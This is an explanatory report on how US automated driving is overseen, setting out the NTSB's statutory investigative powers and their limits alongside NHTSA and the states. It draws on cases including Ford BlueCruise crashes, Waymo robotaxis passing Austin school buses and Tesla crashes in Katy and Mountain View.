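# Regulatory oversight of automated driving in the United States: the NTSB's role and the limits of its investigative authority

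## Who oversees automated driving in the United States?

No single authority in the United States oversees automated driving, in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. In some cars a person must still supervise, and in others nobody sits at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles and can compel manufacturers to recall defective ones. The states license drivers, register vehicles and decide whether a company needs a permit before it tests driverless cars on their roads. Which of these powers matters for a particular car depends on how much of the driving it does.

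### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. NHTSA uses these levels in its publications and regulatory actions.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as automatic emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both together | Drives, with that support |
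| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and remains responsible |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop without help if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Performs the whole driving task wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

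A system at Level 3, 4 or 5 is an automated driving system (ADS). A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as road type, speed and weather. Cars that consumers can buy have systems no higher than Level 2, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview updated in April 2026.

San Antonio, Texas, has both Level 2 vehicles and vehicles with an ADS. One of the Level 2 vehicles is the Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers one collision in San Antonio and another in Philadelphia, describes the 2022 version in detail. BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the car ahead,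 with lane centring. Hands-free driving works at up to 80 mph on what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways with detailed digital maps. On other roads the driver must hold the wheel. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes, and the first alert comes after the driver has looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds.

At night on a fast highway, a driver using Ford's BlueCruise is the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car, even when driving hands-free. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridge supports can resemble stopped cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may still respond, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect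 current systems of this type to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. Drivers can also switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise. In the manual, Ford tells owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times but does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

The other vehicle is a driverless taxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The passenger chooses a destination and does none of the driving. This is Level 4 because the car drives itself only within limits that Waymo sets, including geographical ones. In Nashville, for instance, Waymo offered rides to teenagers across 50 square miles (Waymo, 2026).

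### Why the line at Level 2 matters

The two cars differ legally because the Ford has a driver, though they may look equally automatic to other people on the road. States already license that driver and hold them to the traffic laws, so a Level 2 car needs no testing permit, and anyone with an ordinary licence can buy one and turn on the system.

A driverless car has no human driver for the state to license. In response, some states require developers to show how they will manage risk before they test an automated driving system (ADS) on public roads. Many other states have no such requirement, according to the NTSB, and there is no federal rule on risk management. Developers can send NHTSA an assessment of their own safety, but this is voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate the reports. NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems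 or an ADS, with separate criteria for each.

The manufacturer largely decides whether a car's system counts as driver assistance or automated driving. SAE's levels describe how the maker intends the driver and the system to share the work, not how well the software drives. A highly capable system therefore remains at Level 2 as long as its maker tells the driver to supervise it.

Tesla has products under both sets of rules. It sells customers a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, in which some cars travel with no human driver. In October 2026, the company was promising unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). If Tesla keeps that promise through a software update, a car that a customer already owns could move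 from one set of rules to the other.

### The investigator, the regulator and the states

The NTSB investigates accidents in the air, on railways, at sea, in pipelines and on roads. On the roads, it has to select a small number of crashes that may hold wider lessons. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cited an early NHTSA estimate of 39,345 road deaths in 2024, about 110 a day. The NTSB has followed driving automation since a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016. At the end of an investigation, it states a probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which the recipients may decline.

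Congress created the board in 1966, in the same law that established the Department of Transportation, and at first housed it there. This was a weakness because an investigator may have to conclude that the department's own rules, or its failure to write any, contributed to a crash. Congress removed the board from the department through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect in 1975. It reasoned that no agency could do this work properly unless it was separate from all the others.

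The NTSB blames "inaction" by the Department of Transportation and NHTSA for the inconsistent data that Level 2 cars record. It says the inconsistency hinders both crash investigations and NHTSA's own search for defects.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding performance requirements for new vehicles, and investigates possible defects in vehicles already on the road. Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and road use. An automated driving system (ADS) strains this division because it is part of the vehicle but does the driving.

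### Self-certification, recalls and beta software

American manufacturers do not need government approval before they sell a car. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA may check afterwards. If no standard covers a feature, the manufacturer does not have to certify it.

Tesla needs approval to sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in European countries, but it needed no comparable permission in the United States. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's third-quarter results, lists Croatia, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia as the latest countries to approve the system, bringing the European Union total to nine. NHTSA tends to ask its questions later. It sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company had certified the Cybercab, which Tesla built for its taxi service. Tesla asked for more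 time, and NHTSA allowed it 30 days. The answers were due on 30 October 2026, eight weeks after Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin.

In a recall, a manufacturer must tell owners about a safety defect or a failure to meet a federal standard, and fix it free of charge. The manufacturer may start the recall itself or under pressure from NHTSA, which can order one if necessary. For driving software, the fix is often an update that the car downloads, so owners may not need to visit a garage.

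Beta software is software that a company releases while still describing it as unfinished and in testing. In October 2020, Tesla began giving selected customers a beta version of Full Self-Driving to use on public roads. Critics object that other road users never agreed to take part in the test.

### The main products and their scale in late 2026

Most of the investigations and disputes over automated driving involve four products, which are Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, BlueCruise, and Waymo. Autopilot, which dates from 2015, combines cruise control with automatic steering and was in use in the Williston crash. Full Self-Driving extends the automation to city streets, junctions and turns. Tesla added "Supervised" to its name in 2024, and the driver must still watch the road.

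Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions worldwide at the end of September 2026, 67 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the company results that 苏 reported. The American share must be large, because Tesla counted only a little over 100,000 users in the European Union and said that more than three-quarters of its new cars in North America now came with a subscription. An Autopilot recall in December 2023 covered just over two million cars in the United States.

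The number of vehicles with BlueCruise is harder to determine. In January 2025, NHTSA estimated that its investigation of the system covered about 129,000 Mustang Mach-Es. Ford also offers BlueCruise on other models, so the total is higher, though still well below Tesla's.

Waymo has far fewer vehicles, but it is growing quickly. It had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its intermediate target was 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). The service ran in 15 American cities at the end of October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

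Each of these taxis is used far more heavily than a private car. Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. California's utilities commission publishes more recent data on driverless rides in the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, put the September total at 1,528,823, or roughly 357,000 a week. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo drove there were without a passenger. Those miles still expose other road users to the cars, so distance is a better guide to risk than the number of rides. By September, Waymo counted 270 million autonomous miles in all, while Tesla's driverless taxis had covered about two million.

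### Who can act, and when

By these numbers, most Americans who encounter driving automation encounter systems that still depend on a human driver, and federal requirements are most limited for those systems. "Automakers are left to create and test to their own standards," Homendy said in March 2026, when the board met to consider the two Ford crashes. Her remark was slightly overstated, because NHTSA had already issued a standard for automatic emergency braking that covers stationary vehicles ahead at highway speed and in the dark. But there was no such standard for the overall performance of a Level 2 system or for the cameras meant to keep its driver attentive.

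The NTSB spent two years on those crashes. Its investigators worked out where one driver had been looking in the five seconds before impact, and tested whether Ford's camera could tell a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in front of it. The board issued six new recommendations, but neither Ford nor the government has to adopt any of them. In 2017, the board had asked NHTSA for a way to verify that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. That request was still on the board's list of open priorities in April 2026.

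The NTSB studies crashes involving automated driving most closely, but it cannot require changes. NHTSA could turn the NTSB's requests into law by writing standards that apply before a car is sold. It has mostly relied instead on defect investigations and recalls, which begin once the cars are on the road.

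## What can the NTSB do after a highway crash, and what can it not do?

The NTSB has broad powers to find out why a crash happened, but it cannot make anyone act on its findings. Congress set out these powers in chapter 11 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The chapter covers accidents in all modes of transport but treats highway accidents differently from aviation accidents.

### Choosing the crashes

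Section 1132 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft. On the roads, section 1131(a)(1)(B) requires it to investigate only the accidents that "the Board selects". Congress set no criteria for that choice, so the Board may leave a crash to the police no matter how many people died.

The NTSB's Office of Highway Safety chooses which crashes to investigate by its own criteria. It looks for crashes that have national implications, kill many people or involve new technology, and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) gives automated vehicles as an example of new technology. A crash involving automation is therefore more likely to be selected than it would be on its death toll alone, but it still competes for selection with school bus crashes, motorcoach fires and pile-ups in work zones. The office had 21 open investigations at the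 end of 2025, and the annual report describes only two of them, the Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, as involving partial automation.

The highway office is much smaller than the aviation office. The table's activity figures cover calendar year 2025 and come from the annual report. Its staff and spending figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and come from the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

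| | Highway | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations launched | 16 | 166 |
| Investigation reports issued | 7 | 1,357 |
| New safety recommendations | 31 | 39 |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 33 | 118 |
| Spending | $11.0 million | $39.7 million |

NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in the same year, according to Smart Cities Dive. A full highway team has an investigator in charge and five specialists, who cover the vehicle, the road, human performance, survival and commercial carriers. Two crash reconstruction experts support all of the office's investigations. The NTSB as a whole shrank from 445 employees in fiscal year 2024 to 416 by the end of September 2025, through retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze.

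Homendy told a House hearing in 2022 that the NTSB would need about 600 staff and $250 million a year to work at full efficiency, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Asks for Funding & Personnel Increases, Expanded & Clarified Authorities*. For fiscal year 2026, the agency had $145 million, enough for 445 staff.

Because the Board picks unusual crashes, its findings can show how a driving system fails but not how often. Its two investigations of Ford's BlueCruise, for example, can't be used to estimate how often BlueCruise cars crash. Because the Board takes on few cases, an investigation that goes wrong or runs late is also slow to replace. Since 2024, the Board has had to explain the delay to two congressional committees when a report takes more than two years, and then update them every 90 days. The BlueCruise report came out on 31 March 2026, about a month past the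 two-year mark for both crashes.

### Working alongside a state

Until May 2024, section 1131(a)(1)(B) covered highway accidents that the Board selected "in cooperation with a State". Section 1210 of the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2024), Public Law 118-63, replaced that phrase and made the federal investigation "concurrent with any State investigation". It also requires the Board and the state agencies to coordinate so that both have timely access to the information they need, including for the state's criminal and enforcement work.

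The NTSB had asked Congress to revise the old phrase. A reluctant police force or prosecutor could read it as making the federal investigation depend on the state's cooperation. This was a practical problem because police usually arrive first and take custody of the car, the driver's phone and any video. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes the amendment as clarifying that the NTSB's authority is separate from the state's, though both apply at the same time.

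NTSB investigators can now open a case without the state's agreement and can point to a legal duty when they ask for evidence. But Congress did not define "timely", set a penalty for a state that withholds evidence, or give the Board priority over state investigators. If a prosecutor is keeping a wrecked car for a manslaughter trial, the two sides must still negotiate over who examines it first. The duty also applies to the NTSB, so a state prosecutor can ask for information that the NTSB has gathered.

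In January 2025, more than seven months after the amendment, the NTSB's own regulation, 49 CFR 831.30, still provided for highway investigations "in cooperation with" state or local authorities, according to FindLaw's *Authority of NTSB in highway investigations*. The statute prevails over a conflicting regulation, so the older wording should not restrict the Board, though an uncooperative agency could cite it to argue otherwise.

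The same regulation requires any federal, state or local agency that investigates the same highway crash to give the NTSB its results. Outside highway cases, the NTSB may only request a federal agency's results, and only if that agency's investigation is aimed at safety improvements or remedies (FindLaw, *Priority of NTSB investigations*).

### Priority over other federal agencies

The NTSB has priority over other federal investigators. Under section 1131(a)(2), it must let other federal agencies participate appropriately in its investigation, but they may not help decide the probable cause. NHTSA, for instance, has no part in the Board's decision on whether a gap in NHTSA's rules contributed to a crash.

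The Board loses priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, concludes that the circumstances of the crash "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then takes the lead, although the NTSB may continue its own work. This exception would cover a driver who used a car as a weapon, but not normally one who was drunk or watching a video while the car steered, since those cases involve recklessness or negligence and usually go to state prosecutors.

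Although the NTSB's investigation has priority, Section 1131(a)(3) leaves other agencies free to investigate the same accident under their own laws and to get information directly from the companies and witnesses. NHTSA can therefore look for a safety defect while the NTSB looks for a cause, and the two agencies must promptly exchange appropriate information.

The NTSB and NHTSA opened separate investigations after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January. The NTSB admitted Waymo and the local police as parties to its own investigation. NHTSA has no automatic right to be a party. According to the NTSB, the law gives that right only to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Coast Guard, each in its own field, and the NTSB chooses all other parties.

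### Getting the evidence

The Board can subpoena witnesses and documents under section 1113. Its general counsel issues the subpoenas on the chair's behalf. If a recipient refuses to comply, the Board cannot punish the refusal itself and must ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. The court can treat continued refusal as contempt.

Section 1113 also lets the NTSB gather information without an accident. After publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the Board may hold an inquiry into a matter of transport safety. It may then order written reports from government agencies and from any "person transporting individuals or property in commerce", according to the text in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1113*. Read plainly, that phrase covers a robotaxi company but not a manufacturer that only sells cars to the public, so this power applies more clearly to Waymo than to Ford.

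*49 U.S.C. § 1134*, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows NTSB investigators with credentials and written notice to enter the place where a crash happened or where the wreckage lies, and to do anything necessary to investigate. During reasonable hours, they may also inspect related records, processes and facilities. In a robotaxi case, that could include the office where staff remotely assist the cars.

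Investigators may examine or test any vehicle. The Board alone decides how to run a test, who performs it and who watches. A manufacturer may offer to analyse its own camera or software, but it cannot insist on doing so. A test must preserve evidence as far as feasible and must not interfere unnecessarily with the owner's transport service. Investigators can therefore take a robotaxi apart, but they cannot use the testing power to keep the rest of the fleet off the road.

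Congress added a power over data in 2024, in section 1213 of the same act that changed the rule on states. The Board may now require three kinds of material from an operator or equipment manufacturer, or from its suppliers, subsidiaries or parent company:

- any recorder or recorded information pertinent to the accident;
- whatever investigators need to read and interpret it, without undue delay;
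- design specifications or performance data that they need to run their own physics-based simulations.

The new power matters for automated driving because only the manufacturer can decode much of the evidence, and because one company may make the car while another makes the camera or the software. An investigator who had the raw data but could not decode it would have to accept the manufacturer's account of what the car detected. The new power reduces that dependence, but it does not require manufacturers to record any data.

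### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies hand over designs and code more readily if competitors will not see them. Section 1114 makes most of the Board's records public but limits its disclosure of confidential business information. The Board may give such information to another federal agency, to a congressional committee with jurisdiction, or to a court that will keep it confidential. It may also release the information to the public to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the company and let it comment, unless the delay would be harmful.

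The 2024 act widened this protection from information "related to a trade secret" to confidential information in general, including trade secrets. A company may now find it easier to argue that test results or internal safety figures qualify, but section 1114 gives it no right to withhold the material from investigators or to veto a release that the Board considers necessary for safety.

Section 1154(b) bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. If the family of someone killed in a crash sues the manufacturer, their lawyers cannot show the jury the NTSB's finding of probable cause.

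A family suing over a crash can use many of the facts the NTSB gathers. NTSB regulations distinguish the Board's report, which contains its conclusions, from the factual reports that individual investigators write. Only the factual reports are admissible, so a jury may learn how fast the car was going and whether it alerted the driver. NTSB employees may testify about facts they observed but may not give opinions on the cause, so the family must hire its own expert for that.

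The bar on using Board reports as evidence applies only to suits for damages. NHTSA can open a defect investigation based on a Board report, and a legislature can cite one in support of a bill. A manufacturer that cooperates with the NTSB therefore has some protection in a jury trial for damages but very little protection from action by NHTSA.

### Repeated events without a collision

Waymo's automated vehicles in Austin, Texas, had illegally passed stopped school buses about two dozen times by January 2026, according to the school district's count reported in Claims Journal (2026). None of these events involved a collision, but the NTSB opened an investigation, which raises the question of whether its statute covers events without one.

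The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

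The most likely legal basis is section 1131(a)(1)(F), which covers "any other accident related to the transportation of individuals or property". The Board may use this clause if it decides that the accident is catastrophic, that it involves "problems of a recurring character", or that investigating it would carry out the purposes of the chapter. Two dozen similar violations by cars running one company's software are plainly a recurring problem, but they may not count as an "accident".

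The wording of the statute gives some support to each side. Section 1101 defines an accident as something that "includes" damage to vehicles or their destruction, so other events could also qualify. The NTSB reads the term broadly in 49 CFR 831.1(b), reproduced by CustomsMobile, where it counts "incidents" and "mishaps" as accidents.

However, a company could argue that Congress deliberately left incidents out of the highway clause. Congress wrote "accident or incident" in the railway clause of section 1131 but only "accident" in the highway clause and the catch-all, and it revised the railway and highway clauses together in 2024. The NTSB's regulation would not settle the matter, because a Supreme Court decision that same year ended the requirement that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

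The NTSB's account of the Austin investigation does not name the clause the agency relied on for its authority to investigate. Waymo has had no reason to contest that authority, because it joined the investigation as a party. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, welcomed the chance to give the NTSB "transparent insights into our safety-first approach".

The catch-all can therefore probably support such an investigation while the company cooperates, but it is a less certain basis for a subpoena that the company resists. The Board may also conduct special studies of safety problems, and it may hold an inquiry under section 1113 even without an accident.

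### What the Board cannot order

The NTSB cannot order a recall, fine a manufacturer for a dangerous design, halt a deployment or write a rule. In its budget request, the agency states that it may not regulate equipment, personnel or operations, or begin enforcement action. Its chair told Congress in testimony that it does not certify equipment either. The civil penalties in chapter 11 concern aircraft accidents, for example when someone fails to preserve wreckage.

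In Austin, for example, the school district asked Waymo in 2025 to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo told NHTSA that it would recall 3,067 vehicles for another software update. The event with the remote assistant happened a month later.

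By then the NTSB was monitoring the violations, and it soon opened a formal investigation. It could question Waymo's engineers and demand the car's data, but it could not require the pause the district wanted. After another Waymo car passed a bus on 25 March, the NTSB added the event to the existing case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

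The NTSB can issue recommendations at any point in an investigation, without waiting for its final report, and can mark them urgent if people may soon die in a similar accident. It issued seven urgent highway recommendations in 2025. Recipients may decline a recommendation even if it is urgent.

### Should the investigator have enforcement powers?

One argument for leaving the NTSB without enforcement powers is that investigators need engineers to speak candidly about what their system did and what had worried them before the crash. If the agency could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would have good reason to limit every answer to what a subpoena required. The investigation would become more adversarial and would probably take longer.

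Giving the NTSB regulatory powers would also compromise its independence. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation so that it would not have to judge its parent department's rules, and if the Board regulated, it would have to judge its own. A regulator must weigh costs and defend its rules in court, whereas the Board can recommend what it thinks would save lives without first proving that it could impose the measure.

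Present law only partly protects companies, which weakens the argument from candour. NHTSA can obtain the same facts and act on them, state prosecutors may now ask for them, and claimants can use factual reports in court, so a cautious company already has reasons to say little. Waymo's welcome to the NTSB is not strong evidence of candour, since a company can easily make a public statement without being candid. The argument from independence is stronger because it does not depend on how companies behave.

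Supporters can also point out that persuasion often works. The NTSB calculates that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. That figure covers every mode of transport and excludes recommendations that are still open, such as the 2017 one to confine Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. Sometimes the NTSB can bring about a change without a formal recommendation. After a motorcoach crash in Pembroke, New York, investigators encouraged the state to check seat belts during roadside bus inspections, and it adopted the policy.

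Critics of the present arrangement have a stronger case on automated driving than that overall figure suggests. In aviation, the Board's recommendations usually go to a regulator that approves aircraft before they fly and controls how airlines use them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the Board issued urgent recommendations on helicopter traffic in March, and it says the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. NHTSA has no comparable control over cars before they are sold. If it does not act on a recommendation about driving software, the manufacturer alone decides whether to change anything.

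The length of NTSB investigations makes this problem worse. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report on the Austin events to take 12 to 24 months. By the time the Board determines a cause, Waymo may have replaced the software that investigators studied and put thousands more cars on the road.

Even so, this is a better argument for strengthening the regulator than for giving the investigator enforcement powers. NHTSA can already compel a recall, and it has information on far more crashes than an office that launches 16 investigations a year. If the Board could order recalls, it would base them on a few selected crashes, and its earlier orders would become part of the evidence in later crashes. A smaller reform that keeps investigation separate from enforcement would be for Congress to require manufacturers to answer the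 Board's recommendations in writing, as the Department of Transportation already must.

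## How does an NTSB crash investigation proceed?

An NTSB crash investigation usually takes one to two years. It starts with a decision to investigate and ends with a statement of probable cause and, in most cases, recommendations. The companies and agencies involved help investigators collect facts but do not take part in the analysis that follows. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the stages overlap because investigators may analyse one kind of evidence while waiting for another.

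A crash in Katy, Texas, near Houston, illustrates the early stages. At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight on at the end of a residential street where traffic must turn right, left the road and hit a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver had minor injuries. He told police that he had switched on the car's self-driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system.

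### The decision to investigate

The director of the NTSB's Office of Highway Safety may order an investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the agency starts by monitoring the situation and assessing the available facts. It then tells the people and organisations likely to be affected how large its response will be.

The NTSB took five days to decide to investigate the Katy crash. Homendy said on 24 June that the agency was considering an investigation, and it opened one the same day, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). By then, NHTSA had begun its own inquiry, Avila's family had sued Tesla, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had posted details of the car's data on X. The NTSB said it would examine how engaged the driver was and how the driver and the automation performed.

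Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. In mid-July he was in jail, with bond set at $150,000 and a court date of 10 August, according to the local outlet Covering Katy News. The charge does not by itself end the NTSB's priority over the FBI, because manslaughter in Texas means causing a death recklessly, not intentionally.

### Gathering the evidence

An investigator-in-charge runs the fieldwork, even when a Board member travels to the scene as the agency's spokesperson. At the first meeting, the investigator-in-charge names the parties, which are outside organisations that supply technical knowledge, and assigns their staff to groups. Each group documents one aspect of the accident under an NTSB investigator.

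The NTSB describes the groups' work in guidance attached to its *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that parties sign. The groups usually meet at the end of each day to report their progress. Before members leave the scene, they sign a shared set of field notes. Anyone who still disagrees with a detail is expected to sign anyway and write the objection into the notes. The NTSB investigator later turns the notes into a factual report. Group members may comment on the draft, but the investigator decides the final text.

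In the Ford investigations, the NTSB aligned laser scans of the wrecked vehicles to work out how they had collided. In the Philadelphia case, it also had images from the Ford's forward camera, taken once a second starting two seconds before the impact. In Katy, a security camera recorded the Tesla's path, and investigators recovered accelerator pedal and speed data from the car.

### What the preliminary report settles

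The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month. For the Katy crash, it did so on 15 July, 26 days afterwards. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

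These findings largely resolved the public dispute over whether the software had been on. The driver had engaged it, as he told police, and had also overridden it, as Elluswamy wrote on 22 June. Bloomberg News summarised Elluswamy's post as saying that the system "wasn't engaged", but that stronger claim appears in neither his quoted words nor the NTSB's report.

In its preliminary report, the NTSB left the cause open. It did not say why the driver pressed the accelerator, how long before the crash he did so, what the software was doing with the steering by then, or whether the car gave any warning. Why he pressed it matters for prevention, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake needs different safeguards from one who speeds up deliberately. Investigators could also ask whether Tesla should have designed the car to resist such acceleration towards the end of a residential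 street.

Some news reports overstated the evidence. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the NTSB had found that the driver, "not FSD", caused the crash. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (2026) was more cautious, but even suggesting that the software was not to blame was premature. The Board can name several causes for one crash, and it has blamed both a driver and a driving system before.

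Basic facts can also take much longer than a month to establish. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, killing both occupants. The NTSB (2021) issued a preliminary report 23 days later and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. In October, after a forensic examination of the steering wheel and a study of the event data recorder, the NTSB (2021) announced that someone had been in the driver's seat.

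In June 2026, the NTSB expected to finish the Katy investigation in 12 to 24 months, so the final report should appear between June 2027 and June 2028.

### From the public docket to the vote

After the fieldwork, the NTSB may take formal depositions or hold an investigative hearing. A hearing is normally open to the public, and its only purpose is to gather facts. According to the NTSB, board members do not deliberate at the hearing, and it does not result in a report.

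The agency places the factual reports in a public docket. Parties may submit their own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations by a date the investigator-in-charge sets, and these also go into the docket. Readers can therefore compare a manufacturer's proposed conclusions with the Board's.

NTSB staff then work out the sequence of events and draft the final report, including the probable cause. The parties do not take part in this stage. The director of the highway office can approve some reports under delegated authority, while others go to the Board's members, who vote at a public meeting in Washington.

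The Board met on 31 March 2026 to consider the Ford crashes. The NTSB's agenda, *Investigations into fatal crashes between vehicles operating in hands-free partial automation mode*, began with an opening statement and a safety video. Staff then presented the two crash sequences, the performance of BlueCruise and problems with crash data, and the members held four rounds of discussion. The members then considered the proposed findings, probable causes, recommendations and draft report. Parties and victims' families may watch such a meeting but may not address the Board.

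The members' vote settles the conclusions, although the wording may still change. After the Ford meeting, the NTSB released a synopsis that was "subject to editing" while staff revised the full report, which carries the date of the vote. On 14 April, two weeks after the meeting, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about the resulting recommendations.

### What parties gain and promise

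The NTSB relies on outside organisations, called parties, because it is too small to keep an expert on every vehicle. An organisation can become a party only if its staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical people. In the Katy investigation, the NTSB admitted Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office.

A party learns of investigators' findings long before the public does. Its coordinator receives the field notes from every group, and its engineers can check the draft factual reports of the groups they work in. The party can also pass information to employees who need it to fix a safety problem, but must tell the investigator-in-charge before making a planned improvement. In an announcement quoted by Torque News, the NTSB argued that early sharing lets parties act immediately to protect the public.

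In return, party representatives sign an agreement to follow the NTSB's instructions and withhold nothing relevant. If the company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the investigator-in-charge the results. It may not release information from the investigation without approval, or comment publicly on the probable cause until the Board has adopted the final report. Representatives of other federal agencies do not sign the agreement but must follow the same rules.

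The NTSB does not let anyone who holds a legal position, or who represents claimants or insurers, represent a party in an investigation. Its investigations do not decide rights, liability or blame, and each party representative certifies that they are not taking part to prepare for a lawsuit. A lawyer or insurer would have a client's money to protect and might discourage an engineer from volunteering a damaging fact. The NTSB also keeps parties' lawyers and press officers out of the daily progress meetings (NTSB, 2024).

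Lawyers still have a limited role. A witness may bring one representative, who may be a lawyer, to an interview, but the representative may not add to the witness's testimony or argue for the employer. Parties may also use the factual information in court after the NTSB lifts its restrictions.

In practice, the exclusion affects the two sides of a lawsuit unequally. Tesla's engineers can join the Katy investigation, though its lawyers cannot, so the company will see evidence before Avila's family and their lawyers do. The family has no equivalent role because it has no technical knowledge of the car to offer.

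### Tesla's removal in 2018

The rule against publicity led to an open dispute after a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. The driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla became a party to the investigation, and its representative signed the agreement.

On 27 March, Tesla said that it had not yet been able to retrieve the car's logs and would share no more details until the investigation ended. Three days later, it published details of the drive. It said that Autopilot had been on, Huang had received warnings earlier in the trip to hold the wheel, and the car had not detected his hands for six seconds before the crash. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

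The NTSB said on 1 April that it was "unhappy" with the release. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter the next day that the NTSB was only an advisory body (Fortune, 2018). He said Tesla immediately released critical crash data affecting public safety, and that it would be unsafe not to.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called Musk on 6 April. The NTSB (2018) gave Sumwalt's account of the call in a letter six days later. He had reminded Musk of the earlier breach and told him that the agency typically removes parties that break the rules. Musk had answered that Tesla wanted to remain a party, which Sumwalt took as a promise to comply.

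Around 10 April, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued another statement, this time blaming Huang for the crash. Sumwalt wrote that the statement was incomplete and analytical and "speculated as to the cause". He told Musk by telephone on 11 April that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation.

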